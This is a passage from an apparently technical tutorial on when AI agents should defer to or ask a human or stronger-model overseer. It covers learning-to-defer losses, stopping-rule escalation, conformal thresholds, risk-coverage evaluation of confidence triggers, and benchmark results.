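Here d is 1 if the agent defers and 0 if it acts, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Let a be the chance that the agent is right in the current situation, and o the chance that the overseer is. Acting has an expected loss of 1 − a, and deferring has an expected loss of 1 − o + c. The agent should therefore defer when 1 − o + c is less than 1 − a, which simplifies to:

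**defer when o − c > a.**

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved this rule for the case where deferring carries no penalty, and noted that a penalty is easy to add. If the overseer is always right, o is 1 and the result is Chow's rule. Madras and colleagues showed more generally that learning when to abstain is a special case of learning to defer, in which the overseer's expected loss is the same for every input. Learning to defer also allows for an overseer who is better at some cases than at others.

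Two cases with an asking cost of 0.05 show why this matters:

| Agent's chance of being right | Overseer's chance of being right | Loss from acting | Loss from deferring | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Act |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Defer |

No likelihood threshold gets both cases right, even with perfectly calibrated likelihoods, because any threshold that makes the agent ask at 0.90 also makes it ask at 0.70. A threshold of 0.8 gets both wrong, since the agent then acts at 0.90 and asks at 0.70.

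Mozannar and Sontag also allow losses other than simple errors. A developer could record a loss of 0.85 for the metal bowl and 0.03 for the wrong drink. The rule then makes the same comparison as the value of asking, but a network learns the expected losses from past results instead of the agent working them out from its own beliefs. Because the network takes the whole situation as input, it could learn that a request for "the bowl" is risky when there are two bowls on the counter, even if the policy's likelihood is 0.97. For the mug, the records must count either grasp as a success. If they count only the grasp that a person demonstrated, the network will learn that the agent is wrong half the time, and it will defer.

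### Why training needs a different loss

Developers train networks by changing the weights slightly in whichever direction reduces the loss. This doesn't work with the loss above, because a slight change in the weights usually changes no decisions and so leaves the loss the same. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that leads to the same best decisions when minimized.

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferring as one more option on the list, so the network divides its probability among K + 1 outputs. Their surrogate loss for each example is

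−log p(right option) − [overseer right] × log p(defer).

When the overseer was right, the network can reduce its loss by raising either output. When the overseer was wrong, only the right option counts. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs settle at

p(option) = chance that the option is right ÷ (1 + o)

p(defer) = o ÷ (1 + o).

Both have the same denominator, so choosing the largest output means comparing a with o. In the first case above, the agent's option gets 0.70 ÷ 1.60 = 0.44 and deferring gets 0.38, so the agent acts. In the second, the option gets 0.90 ÷ 1.99 = 0.45 and deferring gets 0.50, so the agent defers. The general form of the loss includes costs by weighting each output by the highest cost of any choice minus that output's own cost. If deferring has a cost of 0.05 and the overseer was right, the right option has a weight of 1 and deferring has a weight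 of 0.95.

The proof shows that this surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that minimizing it also minimizes the real loss, given unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that with a more limited kind of network, minimizing the surrogate may not find a perfect rule even if that kind of network could represent one. The guarantee is a reason to choose the loss, but the trained rule still needs testing.

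A simpler method is to train one predictor for a and another for o, then compare them. This suits an agent built on a large model that the developer can't retrain. Mozannar and Sontag object that the agent then can't specialize in the cases where the overseer is weak. Suppose the overseer is always right in 60% of cases and poor in the rest. A small model could be right 70% of the time on both kinds of case, or 90% of the time on the second kind if it specialized in those. With separate training, the system gets 60 + (0.7 × 40) = 88 cases out of 100 right. With joint training, it could get 60 + (0.9 × 40) = 96.

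### What the records can't teach

Each training example needs the situation, the right answer and the overseer's answer. The overseer's answers take a lot of effort to collect, because people have to work through cases the agent would normally handle. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes.

Learning to defer can catch the mistake with the bowls only if the records contain mistakes like it. If such a situation comes up once in 1,000 tasks, there is about a 14% chance that 2,000 recorded tasks include none. The network would then have no example from which to learn to defer in that situation when the likelihood is 0.97.

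The rule also depends on the overseer used in training. Suppose the expert in the second case leaves, and the replacement is right only 80% of the time. The agent still defers, so its expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.10 if it acted alone. A developer who trained separate predictors could replace only the one for the overseer, but a jointly trained network needs retraining. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies learning while the experts vary.

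### Deferring too early or too late

So far, we have considered each decision separately. In a longer task, deferring changes the situations the agent faces later, and an agent that acts now may still be able to defer at the next step. The losses in the rule therefore have to cover the rest of the task, and the loss from acting has to account for the option of deferring later.

That option can disappear quickly. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks for language-model agents and supplied it at different points in the run. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three tries when the missing information was the task's goal.

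| When the agent learned the goal | Short tool-use tasks | Code repair |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

In the tool-use tasks, an answer was useless by 70% of the way through, but in code repair even a very late answer helped a lot. Answers about missing inputs, such as which data source to use, lost their value more gradually. In the third set of tasks, simulated office work, the agents failed so often that the timing of answers about goals made no clear difference. Each column is based on only about 20 combinations of task and model, so small fluctuations mean little.

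An agent often discovers what it doesn't know only by working, so asking all its questions at the start isn't enough. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on database and coding tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 raised 61% of these problems when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. The best time to ask is after the agent has explored the task but before it commits to a course of action.

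### Escalation as a stopping problem

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when to wait and when to hand over. A small language model writes an answer one token at a time and can pass the task to a stronger model at any point, so the overseer here is a model. The method has four steps:

1. Start with a belief b that the small model's finished answer will be right, taken from its past success rate.
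2. After each token, measure a signal such as the entropy of the next-token probabilities, and update b.
3. Hand over if b is at or below the threshold for that step.
4. Otherwise, write the next token. If the belief never falls that low, give the finished answer.

The update multiplies the odds of success by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (frequency of the signal in successful runs ÷ its frequency in failing runs).

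A belief of 0.60 that a run will succeed means odds of 1.5. A signal that is twice as common in failing runs halves the odds to 0.75, so the belief falls to 0.43. A second such signal lowers it to 0.27. Labelled past runs show how much more common each signal is in failing runs, so high entropy lowers the belief only if it was more common in those runs.

This belief is about the whole run, which is an advantage over combining separate estimates for each step. Lin and colleagues show that calibrated steps don't add up to a calibrated run, because errors at different steps are related. Ten steps that are each right 95% of the time all succeed about 60% of the time if their errors are independent, but 95% of the time if the errors always occur in the same runs. However, Shaikh's update assumes that signals are independent once the outcome is fixed. Neighbouring tokens in real text are not, so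 the method can count the same evidence twice.

The thresholds come from four numbers. A wrong answer costs L, handing over costs γ, each token costs κ, and the stronger model is right with probability q. At the last step, answering has an expected cost of (1 − b)L and handing over has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)L. The small model should therefore hand over when

b ≤ q − γ/L.

This is the learning-to-defer rule again, with q as the overseer's chance of being right and γ/L as the cost. For earlier steps, let V be the lowest expected cost from a given step onwards. The developer starts from the last step and works backwards with

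V(now) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, κ + average V(next step)}.

The first term is the loss from handing over now, and the second is the loss from writing one more token and then choosing again. Shaikh proved that the best policy at every step is to choose between the two by comparing the belief with a threshold.

In a simulation with 40 tokens per answer, L was 1, γ was 0.15, κ was 0.002 and q was 0.90. The last threshold was 0.75, but the earlier ones rose only from 0.02 to 0.08. Generating another token takes little compute and may reveal a lot, so early on the small model should keep going unless it is almost certain to fail. A short-sighted rule that compares handing over only with finishing alone had a first threshold of 0.83 and handed over 62% of the queries after a single token.

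| Policy | Right answers | Computing cost per query | Queries handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Strong model alone | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Short-sighted rule | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Stopping schedule | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The schedule beats the strong model alone only because the simulation makes the strong model equally likely to fail on easy and hard queries.

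Waiting adds little loss in this simulation because a partial answer harms nobody, whereas a robot's partly completed action can do harm. Suppose the same losses apply to a robot that has a belief of 0.60 that it will succeed, and its next step will show whether it is going to fail. Handing over now has an expected loss of 0.25. If the overseer can still take over after every failure, waiting has an expected loss of 0.002 + (0.4 × 0.25) = 0.102. If every failure is permanent, the expected loss from waiting is 0.402. Waiting is therefore better only if the overseer can still take over after more than about half of the failures.

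Shaikh also tested a simplified version on 257 programming tasks, using Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. This version used one constant threshold, so the experiment didn't test the stopping schedule. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. With a threshold of 0.5, the system handed 37% of the tasks to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and solved 74.7%. A rule that waited for the small model to finish every answer needed 43% more tokens to do as well. Abandoning bad answers saved so many tokens that the total was slightly lower than for the small model alone. But each token from the larger model takes more computation, so the system used more computation than the token count suggests.

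The results also show why o should vary from case to case. The larger model solved about 96% of the tasks the small model could solve, but only 56% of those it couldn't. Using the average of 81% everywhere would overestimate the larger model's chance of success on the hardest tasks.

Confident mistakes remain the main weakness. Shaikh simulated them by giving some failing queries the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of the failing queries looked successful, accuracy dropped from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model also handed over 37% of the time instead of 47%, although it needed just as much help. A theorem shows that, with the short-sighted threshold, inaccurate beliefs increase the expected cost of the decision at a given step by at most L times the average error in the belief. The bound is only useful if the developer can make that error small.

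### Help policies trained by reinforcement learning

A developer can also skip the belief and train a policy to choose between asking and acting. Igbinedion and Karaman (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, did this for a simulated robot navigating buildings. They kept the navigation policy fixed and trained a small second network on that policy's visual features and the goal's position. The reward was higher for reaching the goal and lower for asking, with a penalty that grew with the person's share of the actions. During training, a shortest-path program replaced the person.

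The table shows the effect of the penalty's weight in unfamiliar buildings. The help rate is the share of actions that came from the simulated expert.

| Penalty weight | Success rate | Help rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.9% | 71.4% |
| 0.5 | 90.6% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 12.6% |
| Robot alone | 52.3% | 0% |

The robot relied on the expert for most of the route when there was no penalty. With the largest penalty, it largely stopped asking and usually failed when it would have failed alone. This policy is never the best of the four, whatever the expert's time is worth. Suppose success adds 1 to the score and full-time help subtracts w. If w is below about 1.28, the policy with a weight of 0.5 scores highest or second to the one with no penalty. Above that, it is better never to ask. The weight in the reward is therefore a setting to tune, and a developer shouldn't assume it equals the real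 value of the expert's time.

The policy with a moderate penalty also worked with a real person as the expert in a simulated university building. Success rose from 7% for the robot alone to 93% with the expert, who supplied 23% of the actions. The test was small, with only 14 runs in the comparison trial of the robot alone, and the expert already knew the building.

This training needs a simulator, because the policy has to try asking and not asking many times. It also needs a realistic substitute for the person, because a policy trained with a perfect path planner in that role cannot learn when a real overseer would give bad directions.

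### Coding agents that assume instead of asking

Coding agents often have to choose between asking about an unclear request and assuming an answer. Trinh and colleagues designed tasks that measure this choice directly. Each task has three to five gaps that the agent can't reliably fill by guessing or searching. The agent can question a language model that plays the part of a person and replies only when a question targets one of the gaps.

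Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three tries when it had all the information from the start. When it had to ask for missing information, it solved 39.3%, the best result of four models from early 2026. On the coding tasks, the four models solved 67–85% with full information, but none solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. These figures understate the agents' judgement, because a task counts as solved only if the agent fills every gap. An agent that independently notices each of four gaps 60% of the time would notice all four in 13% of runs. Still, no model noticed even half of the gaps in the coding tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol chose its questions poorly in the tests by Tang and colleagues, which suggests that newer models still have this problem.

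One remedy is to use separate agents to look for missing information and to write code. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?* with two agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pair solved 69.4% of a set of deliberately vague coding tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this two-agent method still often misses necessary questions. Its own method looks for questions whose answers would change how the code behaves. With the same limit of five questions, it struck a better balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones than three earlier methods, including Edwards and Schuster's, for all four agents tested.

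*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model give two scores, one for its uncertainty about the request and one for its confidence in the action. The agent must ask when its uncertainty about the request reaches a threshold. The instructions tell the model to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option, which should distinguish the case of the two bins from that of the two grasps. The agent may still ask about the drinks, because the request uncertainty score measures whether the person has a preference, not how much that preference matters.

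The software around the model can also prevent it from asking questions, and retraining the model would not fix that. Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics* found that agent products with built-in tools for asking questions rarely used them, sometimes because the software strongly discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had started writing code.

Where the model is at fault, training can help. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters, with a reward based on

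2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. An agent that never asks scores 0, whereas under a penalty alone it could score well by staying silent. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions scores only about 0.15. Training improved both the questions and the share of tasks solved, and the gains carried over between database and coding tasks. But the formula fixes the balance between missed gaps and needless questions regardless of how valuable the user's time is, so an agent trained on it may ask too many questions of a busy user and too few of someone with time to spare.

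### Overseers with a queue

A fixed penalty per question is also unrealistic when one expert answers for many users, because each new question delays the others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) includes the queue in the decision. In its experiments, a language model answers one query per round, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the query to an expert. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting query. The expert has a 35% chance of finishing a review in any round.

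If b queries are already waiting, a new one has to wait (b + 1) ÷ 0.35 − 1 rounds on average. In the last round, when there are no later queries to delay, the system should defer if the model's chance of being right is below

1 − 0.25 − 0.03 × ((b + 1) ÷ 0.35 − 1).

This threshold is 0.69 when no queries are waiting, 0.35 when four are and 0.09 when seven are. An answer with a 60% chance of being right should therefore go to the expert when no queries are waiting, but not when four are. The threshold is never above 0.69 in earlier rounds, when a new query can also delay later ones.

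The system has to learn how often the model is right during operation, and it can check the model's answers only on the queries it defers. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at a certain confidence level. There is a 22% chance that the first three reviews at that level all find it right. A system that relied on this record would estimate the model's accuracy at 100%, accept every later answer at that level and never receive the labels that would correct the estimate. Any deferral rule retrained only on its own deferred cases has the same problem.

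Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy. In a run of 100,000 queries, three correct answers out of three give a lower estimate of 1%, so the system keeps deferring. With a threshold of 0.69, the system would need 39 correct answers in a row before it accepted one without review. This caution uses a lot of the expert's time at first, and a less cautious version did better in all six of their experiments.

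The experiments measured confidence by how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. On medical exam questions, a model with 4 billion parameters was right only 79% of the time when all 20 agreed. On those questions, a system that treated the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the less cautious version of the learning method. On two collections of maths problems, where agreement predicted correctness better, that system did nearly as well as the standard learning method.

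The theory guarantees that the avoidable loss per query shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows, provided that the mix of queries stays the same and the experts are always right. If an overseer with a long queue starts to make mistakes, the case for deferring weakens because o falls and the loss from waiting rises.

### A conformal threshold on a learned score

None of these guarantees limits how often a particular trained agent will act alone and be wrong. A developer can add such a limit by applying conformal risk control to a learned score, such as the estimated gain from deferring, o − c − a. This score is −0.15 for the first of the two cases at the start of this section and 0.04 for the second, so it correctly ranks the second as the one where deferring helps more.

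The developer sets aside labelled cases that played no part in training and counts an error whenever the agent would act alone and be wrong. With 199 such cases and a limit of 5%, the number of errors has to satisfy

(errors + 1) ÷ 200 ≤ 0.05,

which allows nine. The developer starts with a cutoff so low that the agent always defers, then raises it as far as possible without allowing a tenth error. If new cases are exchangeable with these, the agent will act alone and be wrong in at most 5% of all cases on average. A poor score only makes the agent defer more often.

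The limit applies only to the agent's errors. If the calibrated cutoff is −0.2, the agent defers in both cases, even though the overseer is less reliable than the agent in the first. The developer can't simply add the overseer's errors to the count, because deferring more often could then increase the total, which conformal risk control doesn't allow.

The calibration cases also need labels whether or not the agent would have deferred. A log with labels only for deferred cases omits the errors that the limit is supposed to control, so the developer also has to send some randomly chosen cases for review. For longer tasks, the developer can replay recorded runs at different cutoffs if the agent's part in the task ends when it hands over. If the agent continues after getting an answer, the recordings don't show what it would have done next, so each cutoff needs new runs.

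## Testing a trigger before relying on it

A conformal threshold limits how often an agent acts alone and makes a mistake, but it doesn't show whether a different trigger could meet the same limit with fewer questions. To find out, a developer has to run several triggers on the same labelled cases and compare the remaining errors.

### Error at each answered share

Researchers who study systems that may decline to answer call their field selective prediction. Its standard test takes three steps:

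1. Record the agent's choice and its confidence in every labelled case.
2. Sort the cases from most to least confident.
3. For each answered share, keep that share from the top of the list and calculate the error rate among the cases kept.

Plotting the error rate against the answered share gives a risk-coverage curve. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with formalizing this approach in 2010. An agent that can ask for help does so in the cases below the cut, so an answered share of 80% means a help rate of 20%.

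Suppose an agent has made ten decisions, seven right and three wrong, and a developer wants to choose between two confidence scores, X and Y. Each row of the table adds the decision with the next highest score.

| Cases answered | Case added by X | Error rate with X | Case added by Y | Error rate with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0% | Right | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 0% | Right | 0% |
| 3 | Wrong | 33% | Right | 0% |
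| 4 | Right | 25% | Right | 0% |
| 5 | Right | 20% | Right | 0% |
| 6 | Right | 17% | Wrong | 17% |
| 7 | Right | 14% | Wrong | 29% |
| 8 | Right | 12.5% | Wrong | 37.5% |
| 9 | Wrong | 22% | Right | 33% |
| 10 | Wrong | 30% | Right | 30% |

If the agent acts alone in half the cases, it makes no mistakes with trigger Y and is wrong 20% of the time with trigger X. If it acts alone in 80% of cases, X is much better, and Y is worse than asking at random. An agent that asked at random would have an average error rate of 30%, however often it acted alone.

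AUROC is the chance that a score gives a randomly chosen right decision more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. X puts 16 of them in the right order and Y puts 15, so their AUROCs are 0.76 and 0.71. X has the higher AUROC, but a developer who wants the agent to act alone half the time would do better with Y. AUROC counts every pair equally, while the result at a threshold depends only on which cases fall on each side of it. X puts one wrong decision near the top of its list, and its good ordering further down can't make up for that.

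The area under the risk-coverage curve is another common summary, and lower is better. The ten error rates average 0.174 for X and 0.146 for Y, so Y does better on this measure. Neither summary replaces the error rate at the share the developer plans to use.

The cost of asking determines which share that should be. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a formula that ties a point on the curve to its threshold. With Chow's threshold of 1 − c, it becomes

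saving = answered share × (c − error rate),

where the saving is the drop in average loss compared with always asking a perfect overseer. If c is 0.2, the best point for Y is half the cases, with a saving of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The best point for X is 80%, with a saving of 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.06. If c is 0.5, X saves 0.30 and Y saves 0.25. X becomes the better choice once c is above one third.

When two triggers let a model answer different shares of questions, either can look better depending on the measure. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Wrong answers make up 0.05% of all questions for the first model and 8% for the second, while right answers make up 4.95% and 72%. These figures don't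 show which model is better at choosing when to answer, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Even withholding answers at random lowers the share of all questions that get a wrong answer.

Each point on the curve is also only an estimate. If an agent makes no errors in 50 answered cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker if the developer also used those cases to choose the threshold. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), which sets thresholds for claims about images, corrects for testing several candidate thresholds, using the same kind of correction as the earlier robot-arm example. With 20 candidates, the true error rate could be as high as about 11% after the same 50 cases. The developer doesn't need this correction if the chosen threshold is tested on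 fresh cases.

### Results on exam questions

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared three confidence scores on multiple-choice questions. The first sums the log-likelihoods of each option's tokens and the second averages them, and both then convert the results into probabilities across the options. The third, self-verification, requires a second pass through the model, which is shown its own answer and asked whether it is correct. The probability it gives to "True" is the score.

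The table gives results for Qwen-7B, a small language model. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult reasoning questions, and TruthfulQA of questions about common misconceptions.

| Test | Score | AUROC | Error at 80% answered | Error at 50% answered | Most it can answer with 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average likelihood | 0.555 | 0.369 | 0.362 | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 0.886 | 0.271 | 0.121 | 46.3% |
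| ARC-Challenge | Summed likelihood | 0.753 | 0.235 | 0.148 | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Average likelihood | 0.593 | 0.444 | 0.392 | 0.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 0.667 | 0.395 | 0.351 | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Summed likelihood | 0.742 | 0.375 | 0.257 | 11.8% |

Self-verification is far better than average likelihood on ARC-Challenge. Summed likelihood, which needs no second pass, has a lower AUROC than self-verification on that dataset, but it also has a lower error rate when the model answers 80% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, summed likelihood beats self-verification on every measure. A developer who tested self-verification only against average likelihood would have overestimated its benefit.

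On ARC-Challenge, average likelihood and self-verification rate the same answers, 39.8% of which are wrong. If the model withheld 20% of its answers and all the withheld answers were wrong, 19.8% of all questions would still have a wrong answer, and the error rate among the remaining answers would be 0.198 ÷ 0.8 = 0.248. No score could do better with those answers, and self-verification came close at 0.271. Summed likelihood reached 0.235 because it also determines which answers the model gives, and more of those must have been right.

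Summed likelihood isn't always the best choice. When 80% of TruthfulQA questions were answered, it had the highest error rate of the three scores for two smaller models. Self-verification can do worse than chance. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.363 for TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, which means the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. Rewording the verification question lowered the AUROC for Qwen-1.5B from 0.620 to 0.548. A developer therefore needs to test the exact model and prompt that the agent will use.

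Zhang and colleagues separate the quality of the answers from the quality of the decision to withhold them. At a fixed answered share,

error rate = (original errors − net corrections − errors withheld) ÷ questions answered.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. If training also corrects 5 of those errors, the rate falls to 16%, although the model is no better at deciding when to withhold an answer.

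They used this method to examine TruthRL, which trains a model both to answer and to abstain. When the methods answered the same share of questions, the original model got 84% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained wrong. The figure was 85% when the original model abstained using a threshold on entropy over answers grouped by meaning, but only 59% with a threshold on average log-likelihood. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. Likelihood was clearly the weaker signal in this comparison, but developers may be able to get a better trigger without training the agent to abstain.

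Average likelihood's poor results don't extend to every task. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* describes an earlier image classifier that used its top probability as a trigger. When it answered 60% of cases, its top five guesses missed the right label in only 2% of those cases.

### Results on images and captions

A photograph can have many correct captions, so a captioning model has the same problem as the robot with two good grasps. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging Data to Say No* that calibrated probabilities are often impossible to get when the number of possible captions is unlimited. They instead use a separate model that converts images and text into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are.

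The improved score, MA-PaPSP, retrieves similar images from a large collection and averages the vectors of their captions. It then checks whether the proposed caption matches this average better than versions of the caption with different nouns. The table compares areas under the risk-coverage curve, where a smaller area is better.

| Task | Plain similarity | MA-PaPSP |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning everyday photographs | 0.136 | 0.109 |
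| Identifying pet breeds | 0.169 | 0.114 |
| Choosing between two similar captions | 0.078 | 0.062 |

The improvement depends on the collection. When Sarkar and colleagues replaced it with flower pictures, the area for pet breeds rose to 0.228, worse than plain similarity. The captioning model also matters. Plain similarity scored 0.102 with a strong model, while MA-PaPSP scored 0.114 with a weak one, so the area again reflects the quality of both the trigger and the answers. These tests did not use likelihood as the main baseline, so they can't show how well it would have done.

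Changes to the prompt can also affect confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that vision-language models become overconfident when made to reason step by step. A threshold set in tests without written reasoning may therefore be too low for an agent that writes out its reasoning before it acts.

### Results from agents

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested likelihood as a trigger in complete tasks. At each step, a smaller language model writes out its reasoning and then picks a command. If the command's tokens are too uncertain, a larger model, acting as the overseer, reasons afresh and picks the command for that step.

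The first test was whether uncertainty was higher at bad steps. GPT-5.2 labelled 2,411 steps from 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, as helpful or not. Three scores based on the command's token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71. The same scores had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.68 when computed on the written reasoning, and scores that compared several sampled commands had 0.55 to 0.67. The scores that needed the least computation were the best. But a step GPT-5.2 considered unhelpful may not be one where handing over would have saved the task.

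Piatrashyn and colleagues then ran 400 tasks in ALFWorld and 200 in MiniGrid, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The table gives the results for Qwen3-80B as the smaller model and GPT-5.2 as the larger. The likelihood trigger uses the average log-likelihood of the command's tokens.

| Who chooses the commands | ALFWorld success | Calls to GPT-5.2 | MiniGrid success | Calls to GPT-5.2 |
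|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, with random handovers | 77.0% | 1,487 | 93.0% | 892 |
| Smaller model, with likelihood trigger | 80.8% | 1,447 | 95.0% | 697 |
| GPT-5.2 throughout | 78.3% | 9,898 | 99.0% | 3,820 |

In ALFWorld, the likelihood trigger matched GPT-5.2 with about 15% as many calls. Random handovers nearly matched it too, so most of the saving came from getting some help from the larger model, regardless of when. The trigger's advantage over random handovers was 3.8 percentage points, or about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,800 tasks per method. In MiniGrid, neither method matched GPT-5.2, but the trigger did slightly better than random handovers with 22% fewer calls. The trigger also did better than random handovers with the other pairs of models tested, which strengthens the case for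 it, although random handovers used fewer calls with one smaller model in ALFWorld.

In ALFWorld, the likelihood trigger mostly called for help late in the run, after the smaller model had wasted many steps. This happened because the model became more uncertain as it got deeper into a failing attempt. The number of calls was hard to predict. The researchers chose a threshold that would have produced five calls per task when the smaller model worked alone, but the agent made only 3.6 on average because the help changed the situations that followed.

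*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 environments: 3 grid worlds, 11 video games and 5 robot tasks. At each step, either the agent or a simulated expert takes control. The agent trains on easier or different versions of the tasks and has no access to the expert until the test. Each step of expert control carries a penalty, and the final score is an average over several penalty sizes.

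In a comparison of 23 methods across 19 environments, no method was the best in more than 3. Asking at random, at a rate tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Scores computed from the policy's outputs, such as the top probability, margin and entropy, did significantly better than a detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 environments. These results favour likelihood as the first trigger to try, but a developer can't assume it will beat random asking.

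None of these methods came close to the best possible performance in the harder environments. Danesh and colleagues estimated that best performance by training a trigger with access to the expert and the test tasks, which substantially improved performance in 10 environments. Such triggers usually worked better when they received the raw observations as well as the policy's probabilities and internal features. Policies that learn to do a task alone may therefore not represent much of the information needed to decide when to ask.

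Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, so *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) uses a second, open model to read the same request and the agent's proposed action. The second model either scores the likelihood of the action or gives a probability that it is correct. On 139 difficult coding problems, this probability of correctness had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's own stated confidence. Accepting only the highest-scoring half of the actions raised accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage points on natural errors and by 22 to 30 points on errors that the researchers had inserted. A test with artificial errors can therefore make a trigger look better than it will be in use.

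How well a trigger works also depends on the kind of error. When a tool call lacked a required detail, the probability of correctness had an AUROC of 0.517, little better than guessing. Likelihood can even favour the wrong action, because a common default value may look more likely than the unusual one the user asked for. Zhao and colleagues recommend using separate labelled cases to check whether a high score means a better action.

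They also showed the agent random numbers in place of real confidence scores, a control that other tests of such scores should include. In a coding environment, showing the agent a real score after each action raised its success rate from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers worked just as well. In a second environment, where many errors produced no error message, real scores raised success by about 12 points and random numbers by 4.

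In tests by Lin and colleagues, stated confidence did not consistently beat the step number. The step number may do well because an agent still working at step 45 of 50 is often in trouble. A trigger that only detects long runs may therefore look accurate but prompt the agent to ask for help too late.

### Calibrated steps and uncalibrated runs

Most of these scores rate one action at a time, but a person usually cares whether the whole task succeeds. The earlier ten-step example showed that calibrating each step doesn't guarantee that the whole run is calibrated.

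Lin and colleagues prove this with an example. Suppose a task has two steps, and each succeeds only if the same fair coin flip lands heads. An agent that gives each step a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the task a 0.25 chance of success, but it succeeds half the time. Now suppose the second step needs tails instead. The agent still gives each step 0.5 and the product is still 0.25, but the task always fails.

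For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between them. With the coin this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which is 0.5 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. Multiplication does work if each probability after the first is conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded. In the first version of the coin example, the second step is then certain to succeed, so the product is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the second version it is certain to fail, so the product is 0.5 × 0 = 0.

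Success at different steps was positively correlated for both models that Lin and colleagues tested in ALFWorld. Multiplying the steps' average success rates therefore made runs look less reliable than they were, and an agent that relied on the product would ask a human too often. Overconfidence at each step could instead make the product too high. Multiplying also treats any failed step as ruining the task, which is wrong for an agent that can try again.

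It is safer to have the agent estimate its chance of finishing the task at several points in the run and compare these estimates with what happened. The developer should check early and late estimates separately. Suppose an agent gives an estimate of 0.6 on 100 occasions, 80 early in a run and 20 late. The task succeeds in 52 of the early cases (65%) and 8 of the late ones (40%). Together that is 60 out of 100, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated even though it is badly overconfident late in the run.

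Few runs reach the late steps, and small groups make calibration errors look larger than they are. Lin and colleagues correct for this by simulating a perfectly calibrated agent with the same group sizes. In their experiments, small groups explained most of the apparent increase in error when they divided the results by step.

### What question benchmarks omit

Multiple-choice tests usually accept one right answer. A robot benchmark that did the same would give a trigger credit for asking how to grasp the mug, even though both grasps are acceptable.

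Errors on exam questions also all count equally, so two triggers can have identical risk-coverage curves even if one lets through only minor errors, such as serving an unwanted drink, and the other lets through dangerous ones, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

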